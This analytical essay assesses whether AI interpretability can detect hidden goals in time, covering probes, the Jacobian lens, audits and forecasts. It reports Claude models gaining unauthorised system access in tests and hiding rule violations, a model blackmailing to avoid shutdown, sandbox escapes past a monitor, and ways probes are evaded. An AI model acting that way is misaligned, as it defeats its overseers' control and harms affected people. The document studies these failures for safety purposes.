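Anthropic likewise relied on text to find its own incidents. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and the company found later. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. That search found the same four incidents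 and no others as serious. An interpretability method would have to use very little compute to work at that scale, and there would be little reason to use it when an internet address in the text is enough to identify the incident.

Text is less reliable for working out a model's motives. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 acted beyond the scope of an AISI test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The right fix depends on whether a model in such a case misread its limits or ignored them.

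In April 2026, Anthropic used internal evidence on a question of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document it published about the model's tests and safeguards. Early versions of the model had occasionally broken a rule and then hidden the violation. The company reported that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes, even where the model's written reasoning left its intentions unclear.

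This makes an innocent mistake less likely, but a feature's label is only a summary of the texts that activate it. A feature for concealment could also activate because a model is considering whether someone else is hiding something, or because it is trying not to hide anything. To show that the feature contributed to the misconduct, investigators would have to weaken it and see whether the misconduct stopped.

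### Testing whether a model knows it is being tested

Anthropic did run an experiment of that kind for a related question. Henry recounts that in 2025 it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving. Sonnet never misbehaved, but in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios it said that it suspected a test. So it might have behaved well because it had good values or because it suspected it was being tested.

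The researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented the model's suspicion that it was being tested. One simple method was to subtract the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and for some directions it began to misbehave in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

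If we treat the scenarios as independent trials, 100 clean results are consistent with a true misbehaviour rate of up to about 3 per cent. The highest rates under steering are well above that, although they come from the worst of several settings, most of which gave between 0 and 5 per cent. The random directions are a good baseline because they make it unlikely that the steering simply damaged the model.

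Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved slightly less often than its predecessor, which had done so about 11 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks the model was not scheming and that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles. The steering experiment can't confirm that interpretation, but it did show that the behavioural result of zero was too favourable. This is probably the clearest published case of internal evidence changing the apparent result of a safety test on a frontier model.

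### Probes in deployed systems

Probes are interpretability's most established practical use and one of its simplest. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their work had informed the deployment of probes that help detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Probes that worked on short prompts had often failed on long ones. The team solved this with new probe designs and more varied training data rather than a better theory of what the model represents.

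The usual alternative is a separate language model that classifies each conversation as dangerous or not. This works well but takes a lot of compute to run on every message. A probe takes very little because the chatbot has already computed the activations. Both DeepMind and Anthropic got their best results by combining the two. In Anthropic's version, classifiers that use little compute screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

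Suppose the cheap stage costs 0.5 per cent as much as the expensive one and passes on 2 per cent of exchanges. The average cost is then

0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025

or a fortieth of running the expensive classifier every time. Anthropic reported a saving of about that size, and its system refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Probes do not explain how the model works, but these do a safety job more cheaply than the baseline.

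These probes look for dangerous requests from users, though, and developers can easily write thousands of examples of those. It is harder to build probes for misconduct by the model itself. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect deceptive answers from a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they set it to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chats, it caught between 95 and 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still concluded that it was not good enough to be a robust defence.

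Base rates help explain their caution. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers will include 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 97 of these will also flag about 10,000 harmless answers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. A second method is then needed to sort the alarms, and if that method is reading the text, it may miss the deceptive answers that the probe was meant to catch and reading alone would not.

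Probes are also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. Luke Bailey and colleagues reduced one probe's detection rate to zero. Henry points out that they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, neither of which an ordinary user has. But a developer might accidentally cause the same problem by training a model to avoid setting off the developer's probes.

### The Jacobian lens

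A probe finds only what researchers trained it to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a tool that needs no labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, which describes the aim as finding what Claude "could talk about, if asked".

The tool is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers build and use the lens in four steps:

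1. They take the running list of numbers at a middle layer of the model and calculate how a tiny change to each number would alter the list at the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point.
2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 varied prompts. The average keeps the effects that are common to many contexts and removes those that are peculiar to one.
3. They multiply the activations they want to read by the averaged table, which translates them into the form that the final layer uses.
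4. They apply the model's own output step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and read the words at the top of the list.

In symbols,

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of numbers the researchers want to read, norm rescales a list, and W is the model's own table for turning the final list into word scores. Softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

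For example, suppose each list has only two numbers and the middle layer holds (1, 2). In the final layer, the first number counts towards the word "spider" and the second towards "lamp". If the layers in between swap the two numbers, J swaps them too, giving (2, 1), so the lens ranks "spider" first. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and reads the middle layer as if it were the final one, so it would wrongly rank "lamp" first. In real models, the logit lens often gives unreadable results for earlier layers. The Jacobian lens works on more of them, though its output is also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

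Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, illustrates the lens's purpose with the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Qwen, an open model, answers correctly without writing any reasoning. It presumably has to identify the animal as a spider first, although the word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer. The lens should find such a word in the middle layers. Researchers can then test whether the model is using the word by swapping the strengths of two word directions, such as "spider" and "ant", without changing the rest of the activations. If the answer changes from eight to six, the model was using the word.

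Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that can be made by adding up a few word directions the "J-space". The number of directions must be limited because the vocabulary has more words than an activation has numbers, so all the directions together could produce any activation. The exact limit is somewhat arbitrary. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning that it did not write down. This is evidence that the lens picks out something the model needs, which a list of readable words alone could not establish.

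The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of how the brain makes some information available for speech and reasoning. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, distinguishes the lens, a technique, from the J-space, a claim about how representations are organised. An auditor can use the lens without accepting that claim.

In alignment tests, words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the lens even when the model's output did not mention them. The team also tried the lens on two models with planted misbehaviour. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code. During a safety test, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared. When the researchers removed those representations, some models showed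 malicious tendencies they had not shown before. This agrees with the earlier steering experiment on Sonnet, which found the directions in a different way.

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so it can miss a plan that takes a sentence to describe. The words are only clues, so an auditor who sees "trick" still has to find out who is tricking whom. The researchers also knew what they had planted in the two misbehaving models. A blind contest against a good questioner, like the one in AuditBench, would better test whether the lens helps an auditor who doesn't know the answer.

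### Can anyone give assurance from a model's internals?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is among the most detailed arguments a company has made about its models' safety. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects them in all situations. It gives four reasons for the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately tried to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and tests of the finished models. Interpretability can contribute mainly to the last. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the company rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

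Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

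The argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited will stop working as models improve, perhaps soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

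To see how much an audit could contribute instead, suppose the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal is p before the audit, and that the audit misses such a goal with probability m and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose the chance p that a model has a hidden goal is 5 per cent before an audit. If the audit catches hidden goals three times out of four, the success rate of the teams in Marks and colleagues' game, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent would require an audit that catches about 98 per cent of hidden goals, and nobody has shown that any method can do this. The success rates also come from tests with planted goals, and a goal that a capable model developed on its own might be harder to find.

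Developers can't count on a model's written reasoning to fill the gap either. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes.

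*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The people who made that estimate had predicted earlier in the year that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the models were following instructions, so the result measures their ability to escape, not their inclination to do so.

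AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods, including interpretability, cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Both METR and AISI were judging what can be assured today, and neither found that evidence from inside the models could provide much of that assurance.

### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues call the step from understanding to safety largely untested, and they doubt that current mechanistic methods are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. The record supports much of their criticism. DeepMind and Anthropic built useful probes without having to explain how their models represent danger, and the best tools in AuditBench did not use the model's internals.

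One experiment tests the step directly. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks silently with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it thinks when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the original situations, without interruptions, although it had not been trained directly on them. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing the representations of those words undid most of the improvement.

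An idea about the model's internals led to a prediction, which led to better behaviour. This is only one experiment, and a developer would also need to know whether it works better than training the desired behaviour directly. But it is the kind of evidence Barez and colleagues find lacking.

Defenders of interpretability also argue that the field will be needed more as models' written reasoning becomes less useful for monitoring them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the premise. It found that better pretraining makes models better at reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, and it names activations as another possible source of evidence.

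This is a strong reason to fund interpretability, but it isn't evidence that the methods will work. They can also look better simply because the baseline gets worse. If reading a model's reasoning catches 90 per cent of its misconduct today and 50 per cent next year, a probe that catches 60 per cent will go from second best to best without improving, yet it will still miss 40 per cent of the misconduct, compared with the 10 per cent missed today. The most helpful method would catch cases that reading the text misses. The steering experiments on test awareness come closest, because they exposed misbehaviour where the ordinary test had measured a rate of zero.

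| Use | Best evidence | Baseline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Three of four teams found a planted goal; neuron descriptions helped auditors | Varied questioning, which did best in AuditBench | Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Explaining incidents | Features for concealment were active when Claude Mythos Preview hid rule-breaking | Reading and searching transcripts, which found the known incidents | Active features do not prove a motive; investigators may lack access to the model |
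| Testing awareness of tests | Steering raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from 0 to as much as 8 or 9 per cent | The unsteered test; random directions, which had no such effect | Researchers may not find every relevant direction |
| Monitoring for misuse | Probes informed by DeepMind's research work in public versions of Gemini | A language model that reads each conversation, which is accurate but expensive | The probes look for users' misuse, not for deception by the model |
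| Monitoring for misalignment | A probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in tests; the Jacobian lens brought up unspoken words such as "trick" | Visible reasoning, which is becoming less informative | Too many false alarms at realistic rates; no blind test of the lens against questioning |
| Assurance | No internal method has yet ruled out a hidden goal in a frontier model | Limited capability, which was METR's main reason for judging the risk low | Nobody knows how often audits miss natural misalignment |

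## How likely is it to mature in time?

Interpretability already helps with some safety work, but nobody can yet use it to rule out a hidden goal in a frontier model. Whether that changes in time depends partly on when AI systems become powerful enough for an undetected goal to be catastrophic, and forecasts of that date differ by years.

### What counts as "in time"?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said the company's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that the field would have an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. By this he meant a check-up highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power.

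But Amodei also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If all his dates are right, the full scan could arrive three to nine years after the systems that most need it. Meeting the 2027 goal would cover part of that gap.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a more urgent warning in November 2026. He helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In such a takeover, AI systems would pursue their own goals, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he saw meaningful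 risks even in the next 6 to 12 months.

A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and that his view had changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

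These are one expert's judgements, and a high risk within three years is not a prediction that a takeover will happen by then. Others plan for later dates. In an interview for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the host asked Neel Nanda to imagine human-level AI arriving around 2030. Three deadlines are therefore reasonable to consider: 2027 for Anthropic's goal, 2029 for Christiano's warning, and 2035 for the end of Amodei's longer range.

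### Where the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic has just over a year left if "by 2027" includes that year, and less than four weeks if it doesn't.

One of the most encouraging results so far is a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The team trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards them more when the rebuilt activations are closer to the originals. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team confirmed its findings with other methods.

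The team also had AI agents use the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data. That is progress, because the three teams that succeeded in Marks and colleagues' auditing game all had the training data.

However, the goal is to detect most problems, and nobody has a list of a model's natural problems to check the findings against. In its August risk report, Anthropic still lists several ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and some misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find than expected. In December, Lindsey wrote that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Both statements suggest that Anthropic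 is not yet close to reliable detection. It may be able to find most planted problems by the end of 2027, but little published evidence suggests that it will find most natural ones.

### A rough estimate of the lag

The translation lags measured in medicine allow a rough estimate of when interpretability might reliably detect most problems. The estimate doesn't cover simpler tools such as probes, because they are already in use.

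Suppose the lag follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most lags are then moderate and a few are very long. The chance that the lag is at most t years is

F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 24) / 0.85)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The median is 24 years, as in Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues' study of highly cited medical interventions. The 0.85 sets the spread, and it roughly matches the spread they found.

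If the clock started in 2020, when Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, six years have passed without success. The chance of success by 2029 is therefore

(F(9) − F(6)) / (1 − F(6)) = (0.124 − 0.051) / 0.949

or about 8 per cent. If research runs five times faster from now on, the three years to 2029 count as 15. F(21), which is 0.438, then replaces F(9), and the chance rises to about 41 per cent. At ten times the speed it is about 67 per cent.

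| Speed of research from 2026 | Success by 2027 | Success by 2029 | Success by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| Five times faster | 13% | 41% | 80% |
| Ten times faster | 28% | 67% | 95% |

The table is based on assumptions and is not a forecast. The medical figures come only from successes, so the calculation assumes that interpretability will eventually succeed. If the chance of eventual success is now one in two, every figure in the table halves, and the three chances for 2029 become about 4, 20 and 33 per cent.

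Counting from 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus examined image classifiers, raises the estimate only from 8 per cent to 10. Using a median of 17 years, roughly the figure for medical claims that later studies did not refute, raises it to 13. The assumed speed matters far more than either of these, but there is no historical record from which to estimate it.

The table is also based on a fixed deadline, but AI that makes interpretability research five times faster would probably speed up AI development too. If dangerous systems are three years away at today's pace and both kinds of research run five times faster, interpretability researchers still get only three years' worth of work done before those systems arrive, and the chance of success is again 8 per cent. Automation helps only to the extent that it speeds up interpretability more than AI development.

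Slowing AI development would give interpretability more time to mature. Amodei argued in 2025 that export controls on chips might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take 6 to 12 months. In the calculation, moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031 raises the chance from 8 to 13 per cent at the old speed, and from 41 to 60 per cent if interpretability runs five times faster. Extra time therefore raises the chance by more once AI is doing much of the research.

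### Can AI supply the speed?

AI already speeds up some of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But code is only one input to research, so the number of findings may have grown far less.

Cammarata hopes for "rapid normal science", in which AI agents run many experiments on a network's neurons and circuits. The agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues are an early example. Agents have also done broader alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, such as privacy violations, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models. In all ten categories, it found changes that improved scores on public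 benchmarks without reducing the models' capabilities.

Those benchmarks gave Claude a target. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and says that the benchmarks quantify common failures. A model can score better on a test for deception because it deceives less in general or only because it has stopped deceiving in the situations tested. An agent that receives only the score can't tell which.

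Interpretability has a similar problem, because an agent can write a convincing description of a feature without knowing what the feature does. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic researchers described two features in a language model that both responded to the word "green" and to texts about it. Both were active when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect on the answer, because that feature mainly concerned the codes programmers use for colours.

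The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike in this way. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular question when they suppressed it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that mattered, and scored it by

normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

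A perfect score is 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, which are the usual basis for a description. Its score improved to 0.355 when it could also see which words each feature promoted and which later features it influenced. In a group of five, this means ranking the right feature between second and third on average. The researchers call the problem "far from solved".

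The same difficulty arises in safety work. The team found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and strengthened them in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one of the features led to blackmail when strengthened. A monitor built on a different feature might have detected discussion of desperation but missed the feature that affected behaviour.

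In these cases, an agent can find the right answer by experiment. It can suppress or strengthen each feature and see what changes, thousands of times a day and without human help, so research on these questions should speed up a great deal. Research is much harder to speed up when no available experiment can answer the question, such as whether a model has a dangerous mechanism that nobody has triggered.

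Sentences translated from activations are somewhere in between. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewarded texts for helping to reconstruct the activations accurately, and a text could in principle do that even if it contained a false statement. The team found that the texts became more informative during training, but still checked its main findings with independent methods. If agents produce such texts by the million, people will be able to check only a small sample this way.

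The part of the work that nobody can hurry limits the overall speed:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / a)

Here s is the share of work that stays slow, and a is how much faster the rest becomes. If agents do two-thirds of the work ten times faster and the other third takes as long as before, research runs only 2.5 times faster overall. The chance of success by 2029 is then about 21 per cent instead of 67 per cent. Even if agents did their two-thirds instantly, the chance would rise only to about 25 per cent.

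The slow share probably includes waiting for the next generation of models to see whether a method still works, collecting cases of misalignment that nobody planted, and persuading outsiders to trust the results. Nobody has measured this share, and one-third is only an example.

People can sometimes confirm an idea they could not have found themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda describes how researchers extracted a concept from AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any human, and taught it to grandmasters, who felt they had learned something new. He knows of no other case of people extracting superhuman knowledge from a network, and he thinks chess is easier than most subjects. One reason may be that players can test a chess idea by playing it out, while there is no similar way to test the claim that a model has no hidden goal.

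Some researchers hope that AI systems will eventually do the checking too. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while progress is fastest. Nanda suggests that if developers can be fairly confident that one generation of models is not sabotaging them, they might be even more confident in the next, but he adds that they might not, because the matter is complicated.

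If each generation of models in such a chain has a 95 per cent chance of vetting its successor correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that five in a row do so is only about 77 per cent. A single failure could also make later failures more likely, since a misaligned model might approve misaligned successors.

### A moving target

AI companies may replace a model before researchers have finished explaining it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If he was right, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of them. The company has since moved on to other models. Researchers can use the same method on a new model, but they have to identify its features from scratch.

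New architectures may be a bigger problem than new models, because they could make the procedure obsolete too. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. So far, changes in architecture may have helped, as they did in Cammarata's image classifiers. Cammarata also reports readable neurons in language models with trillions of parameters. But developers did not make these changes to improve readability, so there is no particular reason to expect the next ones to help.

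Models' behaviour has also become more complicated. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, as quoted by Henry, acknowledges that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning. A method that explained a chatbot's single-word answer in 2024 may explain very little about an agent that works for a day.

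As models write out less of their reasoning, interpretability becomes more necessary and more difficult. Researchers often use what a model writes to decide where to look in its activations and to check their interpretation of what they find. If more of the reasoning is unwritten, they have more to explain and a less useful check on their explanations.

A capable model might also resist inspection. Nanda says models know they are language models and may realise that someone is probably monitoring their written reasoning. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched defeats testing, but does not obviously defeat a method that reads its computation. This seems right for a model that has had no practice at hiding its activations. But Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero with inputs optimised to fool it, so a probe can miss harmful activity in a model's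 activations. A model rewarded in training for evading a probe might learn to produce activations that do this without an attacker.

Developers can lower this risk by keeping some internal monitors out of training, so that the model gets no reward for evading them. But if they discard every version of a model that sets off a monitor and keep the first one that doesn't, they are selecting for evasion even though they never trained the model against the monitor.

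### What the older sciences lacked

Interpretability also has advantages that might make the lags seen in medicine a poor guide. Nanda points out that researchers can see every parameter and activation in a network, although they don't know what the numbers mean. Amodei makes a similar comparison with neuroscience, where data are much harder to collect. Geologists had to wait for the US Navy to pay for surveys of the sea floor, but anyone with an open model and a computer can collect activations right away.

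Experiments are also quick and easy to repeat. Some medical trials have to follow patients for five years, but an interpretability researcher can switch off part of a network, run it on a thousand inputs, restore it exactly and try again, often in minutes. Much of the 24-year median must reflect waiting that interpretability researchers don't have to do. This is a better reason to expect a shorter lag than general optimism about AI, because it would hold even if people did all the research.

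These advantages help most when researchers know what to measure. Jonas and Kording had complete access to a microprocessor, but their analyses did not show how it processed information. Coulomb looked for the force between charges because electricians already had a theory that made it important. Interpretability researchers can measure everything exactly but disagree about whether to study neurons, features or parameters.

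Access is also incomplete. Outside researchers can inspect open models, but companies keep the internals of the most capable models secret. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face showed that even an official investigation may get no access to the main model. The full advantages therefore belong mostly to a few company teams, who have other demands on their time.

### Separate forecasts for partial uses and assurance

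Partial uses are very likely to be ready in time, because several already exist. Companies will almost certainly keep using probes to screen for misuse. By 2029, the leading developers will probably use internal evidence routinely when they audit models and investigate incidents, as Anthropic has begun to do. It is less certain that these tools will withstand deliberate attacks. Nanda says people have had little opportunity to try to break probe-based monitors, so nobody knows how well they will hold up.

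Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems is unlikely to be met by the end of 2027, except perhaps for problems that researchers plant deliberately. For problems that arise naturally, success by 2029 is less likely than not. It would probably require AI to speed up the research several times, and researchers would also need a way to estimate how many problems they were missing. The chances of success by 2035 look roughly even, but that forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI research advances.

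Assurance that a frontier model has no dangerous hidden goal is much less likely. Researchers will very probably not be able to provide it by 2029, and it is unlikely that they will by 2035. Nanda no longer expects interpretability to provide robust guarantees. To be confident that a model is not deceptive, he says, people would have to understand so much of it that the unexplained part was too small to contain the deception. He doesn't expect any other method to provide a guarantee either, and compares the task to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you.

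Amodei is more optimistic, but he predicts only that an "MRI for AI" would have a high probability of finding problems, so it could still miss some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. An imperfect scan could still prevent a disaster if its warnings made developers stop, but a clean result would not be enough to justify releasing a model that could do catastrophic harm.
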